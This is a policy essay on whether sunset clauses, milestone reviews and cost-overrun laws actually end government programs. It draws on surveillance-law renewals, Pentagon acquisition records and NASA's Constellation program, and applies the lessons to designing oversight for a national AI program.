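Specific expiry dates may end more programs than general reviews do. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2017) summarizes Bar-Siman-Tov's research on Israel's parliament, published in full in 2018. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, and most of those he studied expired. This does not mean that legislators usually looked at the results and decided to stop, because some laws may have finished their work and others may have been replaced by permanent ones. He found that the use of temporary laws had little to do with experiments or better regulation, the two benefits that scholars most often expect of them.

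A fixed expiry date does not depend on how well a program is doing. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes making sunsets for major federal regulations depend on performance. Each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would periodically compare a rule's actual costs with its benefits. If the costs were greater, the agency would have to withdraw the rule, change it or publish a new justification. Manns also considers assigning the reviews to Congress's auditors, the White House's regulatory office, the agencies themselves or a new body, and suggests a pilot study first.

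This would focus attention on rules that seem to be failing. But it is weaker than an ordinary sunset, because an agency could keep a rule by defending it again. It would also be hard to apply to AI research, where the main benefit may be a discovery nobody has made yet. The Genesis Mission has no targets for a reviewer to use. Congress would need to set them at the start of a program, while supporters are still making specific promises.

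### Congress keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire

At the federal level, an expiry date often has little effect. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reports every year on programs that still receive money after their authorizations have expired. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026. CBO could link 512 of them to current funding, which totaled $494 billion. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire by the end of the year.

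CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* found $516 billion in funding for activities whose authorizations had expired, nearly two-thirds of it for activities whose authorizations had expired more than a decade earlier. The oldest expired authorization dated from 1980. CBO warns that its totals are imprecise, because its analysts have to judge which appropriation belongs to which authorization.

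Each of these programs continued after its "authorization of appropriations" expired, but that expiry is not a true sunset. The authorization shows Congress's spending committees how much money lawmakers had in mind for a program, and the law that created the program usually stays in force after it expires. House and Senate rules can block an appropriation that lacks a current authorization, but both chambers have often waived them.

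A bill that authorized a national AI program "for fiscal years 2027 through 2031" would therefore appear to have a sunset clause without having one. To end the program, the law would have to end the agency's authority to run it on a set date and, preferably, bar the agency from spending money on it afterward. Even a real expiry date only forces Congress to vote on whether to continue, and Congress has repeatedly voted to extend the surveillance power in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress can also end a program early, as it did in 1986 when it closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation years before its legal end date.

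### Staff, timing and a separate vote

A legislature needs its own reviewers to do more than accept or reject the executive's proposals. Daniels reports that, apart from Illinois, the states that dropped their sunset laws had weak legislatures, often with part-time members and little professional help. Baugus and Bose estimate that one review can take several thousand hours of work. A national AI program would need reviewers who can evaluate advanced models, and many people with those skills work for the companies that would hold the contracts.

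The interval between reviews matters too. State cycles run from 4 to 12 years, and on a 12-year cycle an AI program that began in 2026 would not face a decision until 2038. Gersen expects companies and other interested groups to treat a law with a distant expiry date as permanent. Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure peaks at around year five, which is a reason to set the first date earlier. If terms were very short, though, staff would spend much of their time preparing for reviews and good researchers might not join. A first term of about three years seems reasonable, though none of these studies has tested it. Even a three-year review would come far too late if a model turned out to be dangerous a month after renewal.

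A sunset also loses much of its force if supporters can attach the renewal to a bill that has to pass. In a study quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove found less regulation in states with sunset provisions. They thought it helped that each rule had to win renewal on its own rather than in a larger package. Texas has the opposite problem, because its renewal bills must pass and people use them to pursue other causes. The review of its Public Utility Commission, for example, turned into a fight over telephone deregulation.

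In Washington, the obvious way to renew an AI program would be through the defense bill that Congress passes every year. A member who wanted to end the program would then have to vote against the whole bill, including military pay. Congress could require a separate vote on renewal, but it could also waive that requirement, as it does with its rules on expired authorizations.

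## What happened to sunset clauses on surveillance and emergency powers?

Supporters of a national AI program would probably defend it much as intelligence agencies defend surveillance, by arguing that stopping would expose the country to its enemies and by keeping much of the evidence secret. Surveillance powers are therefore the closest available test of a sunset clause on such a program. Congress has put end dates on several of these powers since 2001, and a few have expired.

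### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks and gave 16 of its sections an end date of December 31, 2005. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from one phone to another. Section 215 let investigators demand "any tangible thing" for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006) notes that other sections never had an end date, including the section on "sneak and peek" searches, in which officers tell the target only afterward. In 2004 Congress added a temporary "lone wolf" power to watch foreign terrorism suspects without evidence linking them to a foreign government or group.

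When the deadline came, there was little public evidence to support some of these powers. One section let agents monitor hackers on a victim's computer with the owner's consent. Its supporters mostly described the power instead of giving examples of its use, and the Justice Department said investigators had used it "comparatively rarely." The evidence was stronger for another section, which covered emergency disclosures by phone and internet companies. It had helped in several life-threatening situations, although a search warrant might have worked as well.

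After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 sections permanent in March 2006 and set sections 206 and 215 and the lone wolf power to expire at the end of 2009. In return, critics got new safeguards, according to Yeh and Doyle (2006) in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. A senior FBI official now had to approve any demand for library or medical records, recipients could challenge a Section 215 order before a judge, and the Justice Department's inspector general had to audit how the FBI used its powers.

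Congress then extended the three remaining powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). The first extension was part of a defense spending act and came three months after the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never relied on the lone wolf power in an investigation.

From 2006 the government used Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, through leaks by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The controversy delayed the next renewal, and all three powers lapsed on June 1, 2015. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them but required the government to specify a target, such as a person, an account or a device, in each demand for records.

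The powers lapsed for a second time on March 15, 2020, and Congress did not renew them. In 2018 the National Security Agency (NSA) had announced that it was deleting three years of call records because it had received some of the data without authorization. The House passed a renewal in March 2020 that would have ended the call-records program, and the Senate passed a different version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final text. The law went back to its wording of October 25, 2001, but a grandfather clause preserves the powers for investigations that began, or possible offenses that took place, before the expiry date.

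Only two of the 16 temporary sections of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act expired, and that took more than 18 years. Congress made the other 14 permanent in less than five years.

### Section 702 before 2026

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It let agencies compel American phone and technology companies to help collect the calls, texts and emails of foreigners abroad. Agencies did not need a court order for each target, but a secret court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The collection also picks up Americans who communicate with a target, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name without a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) recounts that the FBI misused these searches to look up people who protested the killing of George Floyd and suspects in the January 6 attack on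 the Capitol.

Congress renewed the warrantless surveillance power in 2012 and again in January 2018, for five or six years each time. In December 2023 its leaders could not agree on reforms, so they put a four-month extension into the annual defense bill, which authorized $886 billion. Opponents in both chambers tried to remove the extension. Reason's *Congress Renews Warrantless Digital Spying Program* reported that the bill passed the Senate 87 to 13 and the House 310 to 118.

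The full renewal came in April 2024, after the House narrowly rejected an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans. The new law banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, with some exceptions, but it also widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. The renewal ran for only two years. Lawfare describes that short term as the trade-off in a victory for the Biden administration and its hawkish allies.

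### The lapse of June 2026

The new end date was April 20, 2026. That month, Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Congress extended the deadline by ten days. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal with new oversight rules and criminal penalties for abuse, but no warrant requirement. To win over Republican holdouts, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a government-issued digital dollar. NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly called the ban unacceptable.

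The Senate did not take up the House bill. On April 30 both chambers passed another extension, of about six weeks. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, could have delayed it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he let it pass because the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to ask the administration to declassify a March 17 court ruling. In that ruling, the surveillance court raised concerns about the tools agencies use to filter the collected data. The senators asked for its release within 15 days, but it had apparently not appeared by June 22.

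By early June Congress seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was the president's pick (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Several attempts at an extension failed, both chambers left Washington, and the law expired at the end of June 12.

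The surveillance continued because a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), lawmakers and aides said that in March the court had approved a year of surveillance. The order is classified, but Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day of collection as March 17, 2027, about nine months after the law expired.

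The law gives companies little room to stop cooperating in the meantime, which some lawmakers feared they would do. The transition clause preserves their duty to comply and their protection from lawsuits, and a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The surveillance court also set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that orders to companies under an earlier temporary law, the Protect America Act, remained enforceable after that law expired.

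After March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Supporters of the program are trying to prevent this change. In November Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the defense bill before the new Congress takes over in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then. He predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year (quoted in Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

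Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms. Demand Progress, a campaign group, and 26 other organizations wrote to congressional leaders on November 12 to oppose using the defense bill for the renewal, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). By late November Congress had not renewed the power, and at the start of December the defense bill was still pending.

### Britain's annual renewals

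Congress has usually gone years between votes on these powers, but Britain tried a much shorter interval. In November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and it let ministers ban organizations and exclude people, including some British citizens, from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the minister who introduced the powers, called them draconian. The act was to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

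Parliament renewed the UK's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, then replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government in 1983, recommended dropping "temporary" from its name, but the later versions kept it. From 1976, Parliament voted on renewal once a year. Members could approve or reject the renewal order but not amend it. The opposition Labour Party voted against renewal for more than a decade from the early 1980s and lost every time, because the government had a majority.

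The annual vote eventually helped to end one power, the exclusion order. An official review recommended abolishing exclusion orders in 1987, and a Labour government left them out of the renewal in 1998. The Terrorism Act 2000 then replaced the temporary laws with permanent ones that kept many of the same powers.

More frequent votes therefore do not necessarily make a program easier to stop. In Britain, the ministers who wanted the powers also led the majority that voted on them, so members of that majority had to rebel against their own party to refuse renewal. An annual vote on an AI program could become just as routine, particularly if legislators received no new evidence between votes.

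### Why supporters usually win

Renewal debates tend to take place amid warnings of disaster. Before the 2024 renewal, former intelligence officials warned of "a self-inflicted national security calamity" if Section 702 lapsed. The government also points out that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. That figure shows heavy use, but it doesn't measure what the government would lose if the law lapsed, because some of the same information might be available by other means.

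The government may not have had a full answer to that question. On June 6, six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify which targets they might lose and how else they could watch them. This analysis would have been much more useful a year earlier. A sunset clause for an AI program could require a similar analysis well before the renewal vote, with a classified version if necessary.

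Secrecy makes the warnings hard to check. Congress extended Section 215 four times between 2009 and 2011, while the public knew nothing of its most important use. In 2026 Wyden had to bargain for the release of a court ruling directly relevant to the renewal. An AI program could have the same problem, since a government might classify its models' most impressive abilities and most worrying test results.

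Supporters also benefit from attaching renewals to must-pass bills, as they did in 2009 and 2023 and hope to do again. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, argues against the tactic on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Both the 2020 and 2026 lapses came when a renewal had to pass largely on its own. This is only weak evidence that a separate vote matters, because the dispute over Pulte might have blocked a renewal in any form.

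Still, sunset clauses have produced reforms, as one would expect if they strengthen critics' bargaining position. The safeguards of 2006, the limits on bulk collection in 2015 and the search restrictions of 2024 all came with renewals. Some of these reforms seem to have worked. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI was no longer conducting widespread improper searches, as it had a few years earlier, and attributed this at least partly to the 2024 law. But supporters can also use a renewal to gain powers. In 2024 they obtained the broader definition of which companies must help with surveillance, and a later attempt to narrow it failed.

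The lapses look more like the result of political deadlock than decisions to end the powers. In 2015 Congress restored the powers within a day, in 2020 the two chambers could not agree on a text, and in 2026 a dispute over an appointment broke up a likely deal. None of the lapses followed a finding that the country no longer needed the powers. A sunset clause can therefore end a security program because of deadlock. That may be welcome if the program is dangerous, but it could just as easily happen to a good one.

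### An end date needs wind-down terms

Surveillance also continued after the law lapsed in 2026. The transition clause set no time limit, so how long surveillance could continue depended on when the court had last approved it. The court happened to do so about five weeks before the April deadline. If the last approval had been the previous June, surveillance would have stopped at about the same time as the law.

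A similar clause could keep an AI program going for much longer. If an expiring law let existing contracts run to completion, an agency could sign a five-year contract the week before the end date and continue for another five years. The president might also continue an expired program under other powers. In their June letter to Rubio, the two chairmen suggested drafting an executive order, "if necessary," to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap. This matters for AI because the Genesis Mission already rests on an executive order.

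Defenders of transition clauses can reply that an abrupt stop would do harm. Agencies could lose track of a dangerous person during an investigation. Closing an AI program overnight might leave its model weights unguarded, or cut off hospitals and laboratories that depend on its systems. Transition clauses may also make lapses politically possible, since legislators can refuse a bad renewal without causing an immediate crisis. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said the June lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk," although he thought it irresponsible of Congress to accept any risk it could have avoided.

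This is a good argument for an orderly wind-down, but not for continuing everything. The 2020 grandfather clause covers only old investigations and offenses, but it has no final date. The Section 702 clause expires with the court's order, but until then agencies can presumably add new targets, because the court approves procedures rather than individual names.

A law for an AI program could ban new training runs from the end date and allow perhaps six months to secure the weights, settle contracts and move users to other systems. It could also bar contracts signed shortly before the end date from running past those six months. If the government closed the program because a model had proved dangerous, six months of continued use could be too long. The law would then have to stop the model's use immediately while still paying the people who guard it.

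## Do milestone reviews and cost-overrun laws stop failing programs?

Milestone reviews and cost-overrun laws, unlike sunset clauses, depend on how a program is performing. The Pentagon has used both for decades on its largest weapons programs.

### How phased approval works

A major weapons program has to pass three decision points, called Milestones A, B and C. For the most expensive or complex programs, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment usually makes the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

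| Milestone | What approval starts | Main evidence | What the government has committed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Work to mature the technology and reduce risk | The military need and a comparison of options | Mostly studies |
| B | Full engineering development | Prototypes, technology assessments and an independent cost estimate | Several years of early technical work |
| C | Production | Test results and a nearly final design | Most of the development budget |

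Milestone B is the most important review. A program that passes it normally enters its main development phase, with an official baseline for cost, schedule and performance. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that programs with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early.

Cost estimates at that point tend to be optimistic because the program's supporters have reason to keep them low. In 2006, Gary Payton, a senior Air Force space official, described the usual sequence, in which a low estimate leads to a low budget, companies bid even less to win the contract, and the government recognizes the real cost five to ten years later.

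The Energy Department has five "critical decisions" for large construction and equipment projects. They cover the need for the project, the choice of approach, the cost and schedule baseline, the start of construction, and completion. NASA uses "key decision points." At the third, called confirmation, once engineers have finished a preliminary design, it commits to a cost and a launch date.

NASA's overrun law is stricter than the Pentagon's. If a project's development cost grows by more than 30 percent, NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months unless Congress passes a law to continue it. Congress let the James Webb Space Telescope continue in 2011 under an $8 billion cap on development, then raised the cap in 2019.

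### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon's cost-overrun law, in 1982 after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. At first the law only required the Pentagon to report cost growth. Senator John Tower compared that to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks," as the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* recounts.

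The law uses two measures of cost per unit. One is the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units, and the other is procurement cost alone divided by the number of units. A program has a "significant" breach if either measure rises at least 15 percent above the current baseline or at least 30 percent above the original one. The breach is "critical" if the rise is at least 25 percent above the current baseline or at least 50 percent above the original.

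After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to tell Congress. Since 2009, a critical breach has carried a presumption of termination, so the Secretary of Defense must end the program unless he certifies in writing that it should continue. He has to find that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would be good enough, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. He must also find that the program is more important than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control further cost growth.

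The Pentagon's director of cost assessment judges whether the new estimate is reasonable. The other findings are largely questions of priority, and the department that wants the weapon answers them. A program that survives loses its most recent milestone approval, must restructure, and generally needs a new approval before it can sign further contracts.

### How a new baseline could hide growth

Suppose the Air Force plans to spend $5 billion developing an aircraft and $15 billion buying 100 of them. The full unit cost is $200 million. A year later the estimate rises to $229 million, an increase of 14.5 percent, which is just under the 15 percent that counts as a breach. The program then adopts $229 million as its new baseline. The estimate rises to $262 million, still without a breach, and the program adopts that as its baseline. The estimate then reaches $300 million, which is 14.5 percent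 above the latest baseline.

Before 2006, this program would never have breached the law, even though its unit cost had risen by half. Congress closed the loophole by also measuring cost growth against the original baseline. Under that rule, the second increase is a significant breach because it brings the cost to 31 percent above the original estimate, and the third is a critical breach. When the change took effect, the Pentagon had to reclassify 11 programs as having significant breaches.

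A program can also breach the unit-cost limit because it buys less, even if prices haven't risen. If the Air Force halved its order to 50 aircraft at the same purchase price, the program would cost $12.5 billion instead of $20 billion. But the $5 billion for development would be spread over half as many aircraft, so the unit cost would rise from $200 million to $250 million, a critical breach. When the Pentagon cut its order for the Small Diameter Bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the program had a significant breach even though the price of each bomb had fallen from $24,000 to $23,000. Since 2012 a program can keep its milestone approval if a strategic change in quantity caused most of the growth in unit cost.

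Managers can manipulate quantities too. The manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter reportedly said the program had cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach." This can work if the canceled units cost more than the rest.

### Few programs end after a breach

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 74 Nunn-McCurdy cost breaches in 47 programs between 1997 and 2009 (*Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, 2011). About a third of the Pentagon's 134 major programs in those years breached at least once. The Congressional Research Service lists 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. Without double-counting the years that overlap, the total from 1997 to 2015 is 94 breaches, of which 53 were critical.

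The Congressional Research Service names four programs that ended after a critical breach: a Navy missile defense system in 2001, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, and later the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios. That is about 8 percent of the critical breaches. Even this may overstate the law's effect, since the Pentagon said the breach was only part of the reason for ending the Navy system. However, GAO lists five programs, including the VH-71 and the Comanche helicopter, that breached and later ended without a clear link between the two. If the breaches caused all five terminations, the total for 1997 to 2009 would be seven of 47 programs, or 15 percent.

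A low termination rate does not prove that the decisions were wrong. Suppose the program for the $300 million aircraft above has already spent $12 billion, and finishing it would take another $18 billion, or $180 million per aircraft. A rival design at $190 million per aircraft would have been cheaper at the start, but it would now cost more than finishing the original. The later a breach comes, the less spending remains, so a sensible official will more often let the program continue.

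Breaches tend to come late. Of the 37 from 2007 to 2015, 20 occurred in production, when the design was largely settled and most of the development money had been spent. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the legal process can also take up to 255 days from when a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach to the Secretary's certification, or 285 if the formal report has to wait for the president's budget.

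### The Sentinel missile

The most expensive recent test of the law is Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. It passed Milestone B in September 2020 with an estimated cost of $77.7 billion. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the program had a critical breach. By then it was on track to cost about $160 billion (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

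Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin delegated the certification to William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, a Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. In July 2024 LaPlante certified that the Sentinel program should continue. The Pentagon put the cost of a modified version at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, the Washington Examiner reported in *DOD restructures Sentinel program after higher-than-expected spending*. That figure excludes the new warhead, which the government expects to cost another $15.9 billion.

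The Pentagon announced this decision without publishing a report on the review, as Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* noted at the time. GAO's study of the breach is also restricted, so outsiders cannot easily check the finding that no cheaper alternative would do. The Air Force may now have to keep Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than it planned. This suggests that the Pentagon had more time to consider alternatives than supporters of a quick decision might have thought. It does not show that Sentinel is unnecessary, because GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) warns that running the old missiles for so long carries its own risks.

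LaPlante also withdrew the Milestone B approval, and the restructuring since then has revealed a basic error in the 2020 plan, which assumed that the Air Force could reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure. In 2025 officials decided that building new silos would be more effective than repairing the old ones. The Air Force now plans to build 450 silos, perhaps 120 of them on land it does not yet own (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The original Milestone B review should have tested the reuse assumption before the main development contract began.

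Six years after Sentinel's first approval, much of its development remains. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of its 15 critical technologies were mature and that programmers had written about 18 percent of the software. GAO could not say whether the 2024 cost estimate was reliable. The Air Force was aiming for a new Milestone B decision in December 2026 and the first working missiles in the early 2030s.

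The program has also changed its next milestone, the first test flight. That flight was to launch from a silo in March 2028. The first five flights will now launch from a pad above ground, starting in 2027, and the first silo launch will follow in 2030. This may well be good engineering, because the team will learn about the missile sooner, but anyone who uses the first flight to judge the program would need to know that it has become an easier test.

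### Restructuring and deterrence

Defenders of the law can argue that counting terminations misses most of its value. A review may lead to repairs that save a program, and the threat of a breach may make managers more careful. Sentinel partly supports the claim about repairs, since its review gave the Air Force a reason to redesign the silos. Without the review, builders might have discovered the problem after work had started.

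The longer record is less encouraging. Of the 47 programs that breached between 1997 and 2009, 18 did so more than once, and one missile-warning satellite system breached four times. Some of these repeats were probably a significant breach followed by a critical one, so a repeat does not always mean that an attempt to fix the program had failed. Still, all but one of the 18 were recertified.

The ground control system for GPS satellites, known as OCX, shows how long a program can keep failing after an attempt to fix it. Raytheon won the contract in 2010 and was due to deliver in 2016, but the program had a Nunn-McCurdy breach that year, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Pentagon continued it for another decade. The Space Force accepted the system in July 2025, found serious problems in further tests, and canceled it on April 17, 2026. The stated reason was that OCX could not deliver what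 was needed soon enough at an acceptable risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026). By then the program had cost about $6.3 billion by the Space Force's count, or more than $7 billion by GAO's.

The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended that decision in late 2025, nine years after the breach. Senior leaders also ended the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle in 2025 and cut the Navy's new frigate from 20 ships to two. GAO attributes all three decisions to long delays and development problems that the programs could not overcome. The Pentagon can stop a large program when its leaders want to, but in these cases they acted only after five to 13 years of development.

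Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the bad programs that officials never proposed. Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. The law may have contributed, particularly after Congress strengthened it in 2009. But the Congressional Research Service also lists tighter budgets, fewer new programs and better cost estimates as possible causes, and says few analysts credit the law.

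Some programs are also now exempt from the law. The Pentagon runs many of its largest efforts through a faster "middle tier" process, meant to produce a prototype or a usable system within five years. Congress excluded these efforts from the definition of a major program, so the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds do not apply to them. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive ones. Breaches can therefore fall without an equal fall in overruns.

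### Research agencies stop projects earlier

Phase reviews appear to work better on small research projects. In 2012 NASA refused to confirm GEMS, an X-ray telescope, because an independent estimate put it well over its cost cap. The project ended before NASA had paid for most of the construction. In 2021 NASA launched a different telescope, IXPE, to make the same kind of measurement.

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for early energy technology, writes "go/no-go" milestones into its awards and can stop paying a team that misses one. DARPA often starts with several competing teams and funds fewer of them in each phase. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which tests whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, began in 2025 with about 18 companies in a six-month first stage. By November it had admitted 11 to a year-long second stage. To advance, a company has to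 convince DARPA's own experts, and one that fails can keep working with private money.

These agencies run many projects at once, so an official who stops one can give its money to another without admitting that the whole program has failed. Each team also knows from the start that the next phase is not guaranteed. Managers of a single giant program lack these advantages. If the Pentagon canceled Sentinel, for example, it would have no second missile design in development to replace it.

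This evidence mostly describes how the agencies work and gives a few examples, so it doesn't show how often they stop the right projects. Early tests can also end a project that starts slowly but would have succeeded later, much as fixed budgets did in Heath's experiments.

### What carries over to AI

A national AI program made up of many projects could use phase reviews as research agencies do. The Genesis Mission already does this on a small scale with its Phase II awards. Reviews would be harder to apply to a program built around one very large model, because most of the cost comes from computers and training runs that officials approve in a few big decisions.

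A review would fit naturally just before each of those decisions. Officials could approve a small training run, examine the resulting model, and release computing time for a larger run only if the results justified it. Like NASA's confirmation review, this review would come before most of the spending, and it would also come before the more capable model existed.

The Pentagon's timetable would be far too slow for AI, because developers could train a model's successor during a review that can take 255 days. A program in critical breach also doesn't have to stop work while the Secretary reviews it. An AI law could instead pause the next training run as soon as a program passed a limit, then give officials a few weeks to decide whether to let it resume.

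Cost is a poor guide to danger. An AI model built within budget can still help an attacker break into power plants. Falling costs could increase the risk, because more people could afford to build the same model. Unit cost means little for software that anyone with the files can copy for almost nothing. A cost rule could catch waste in a national AI program, but the government would need separate rules for risk.

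The 2006 amendment is more useful as a model. If evaluators compared each new AI system only with its predecessor and allowed a small increase in dangerous abilities each time, these acceptable increases could add up to an unacceptable one, just as repeated new baselines once hid a 50 percent rise in cost. Evaluators could avoid this by also comparing every system with a fixed original standard that program managers could not revise on their own.

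Congress would also have to make sure the rules applied to the program. The legal definition of a major defense program excludes any "highly sensitive classified program," so a secret military AI project could be exempt from the Nunn-McCurdy Act however much its costs grew.

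## Why did NASA's Constellation program return as the Space Launch System?

NASA's cost-overrun law could not have stopped Constellation, the Moon program begun under President George W. Bush, because the law measures cost growth against an official baseline and the program's rockets and capsule still had none in December 2010. NASA had spent over $9 billion on them by then, according to Chaplain and Poling's Senate testimony for GAO, *NASA* (2010). President Obama had also tried to cancel the program by that time. Congress agreed to end it but ordered NASA to build a new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), with many of the same contracts, factories and workers.

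### A program larger than its budget

In January 2004 Bush told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020 and eventually send them to Mars. Congress endorsed the plan twice, in 2005 under Republican control and in 2008 under Democratic control. Constellation had four main parts: the Ares I rocket to carry astronauts into Earth orbit, the Orion capsule they would ride in, the much larger Ares V rocket for heavy cargo, and the Altair lunar lander.

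The 2004 plan added only $1 billion to NASA's budget over five years. Later budgets more than reversed that increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of NASA*, so most of the plan's funding had to come from NASA's other work, including the space shuttle, which was about to retire. NASA's estimate for returning people to the Moon rose from $64 billion in 2004 to $104 billion in 2005, and the first crewed flight slipped from 2012 to 2015.

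Obama ordered an independent review in 2009. The ten-member Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, led by the retired aerospace executive Norman Augustine, was to offer alternatives without recommending one, and work on Constellation continued in the meantime. *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation*, the committee's report, found that human spaceflight was on an "unsustainable trajectory" because its goals did not match its budget. Ares I and Orion would probably not fly before 2017, a year after NASA planned to bring down the International Space Station, their first destination. Ares V would not be ready until the late 2020s, and NASA could not afford a lander until well into the 2030s, "if ever."

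The committee expected NASA to solve Constellation's technical problems, and thought that with about $3 billion more a year the program could put people on the Moon by the mid-2020s. The committee's alternatives included paying companies to fly astronauts to orbit and building a heavy rocket from shuttle parts. A shuttle-based rocket would cost less to develop than the Ares V family and keep more of the workforce, but it would lift less and cost more to operate. The report was therefore a stronger argument against the existing budget than for cancellation.

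### Congress forbids NASA to end the program

In December 2009, before Obama had announced a decision on Constellation, Congress attached a rider to NASA's annual appropriation. The rider barred NASA from using the money to end any part of the program, or to start a replacement, until a later appropriations act allowed it. The lawmakers who negotiated the bill said it was too early to change course without a "bona fide proposal" from the administration.

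Obama proposed cancelling Constellation in his fiscal 2011 budget request, released on February 1, 2010. He also wanted to hire private companies to take astronauts to the space station and invest in technology for later exploration. He gave no destination or date until April, when he named an asteroid as the goal for 2025 and proposed keeping a reduced Orion as an escape vehicle.

*NASA's Project Constellation and the Future of Human Spaceflight* (Smith, 2011) describes objections from members of both parties, who doubted that companies were ready to carry astronauts and disliked depending on Russia for rides to the station. Smith found only one vocal supporter of the plan on the committees responsible for NASA, the Republican Dana Rohrabacher. In July 2010 Congress tightened the rider by forbidding NASA to end Constellation contracts for its own convenience that fiscal year.

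### Who should have saved money for closing the contracts?

On June 9, 2010, NASA Administrator Charles Bolden told Congress that ending Constellation's contracts could cost an estimated $994 million. If the program kept that much in reserve, it would be $991 million short of what it needed for the work planned for the rest of the year. Federal law forbids agencies from committing more money than they have, so Bolden said NASA had to slow the program down. He expected contractors to cut between 2,500 and 5,000 jobs.

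About half of the liability belonged to Alliant Techsystems (ATK), which was building the first stage of Ares I. *Surprise NASA move may force shutdown of Constellation program* (Block, 2010) put ATK's share at $500 million, Lockheed Martin's at $350 million, Boeing's at $81 million and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne's at $48 million.

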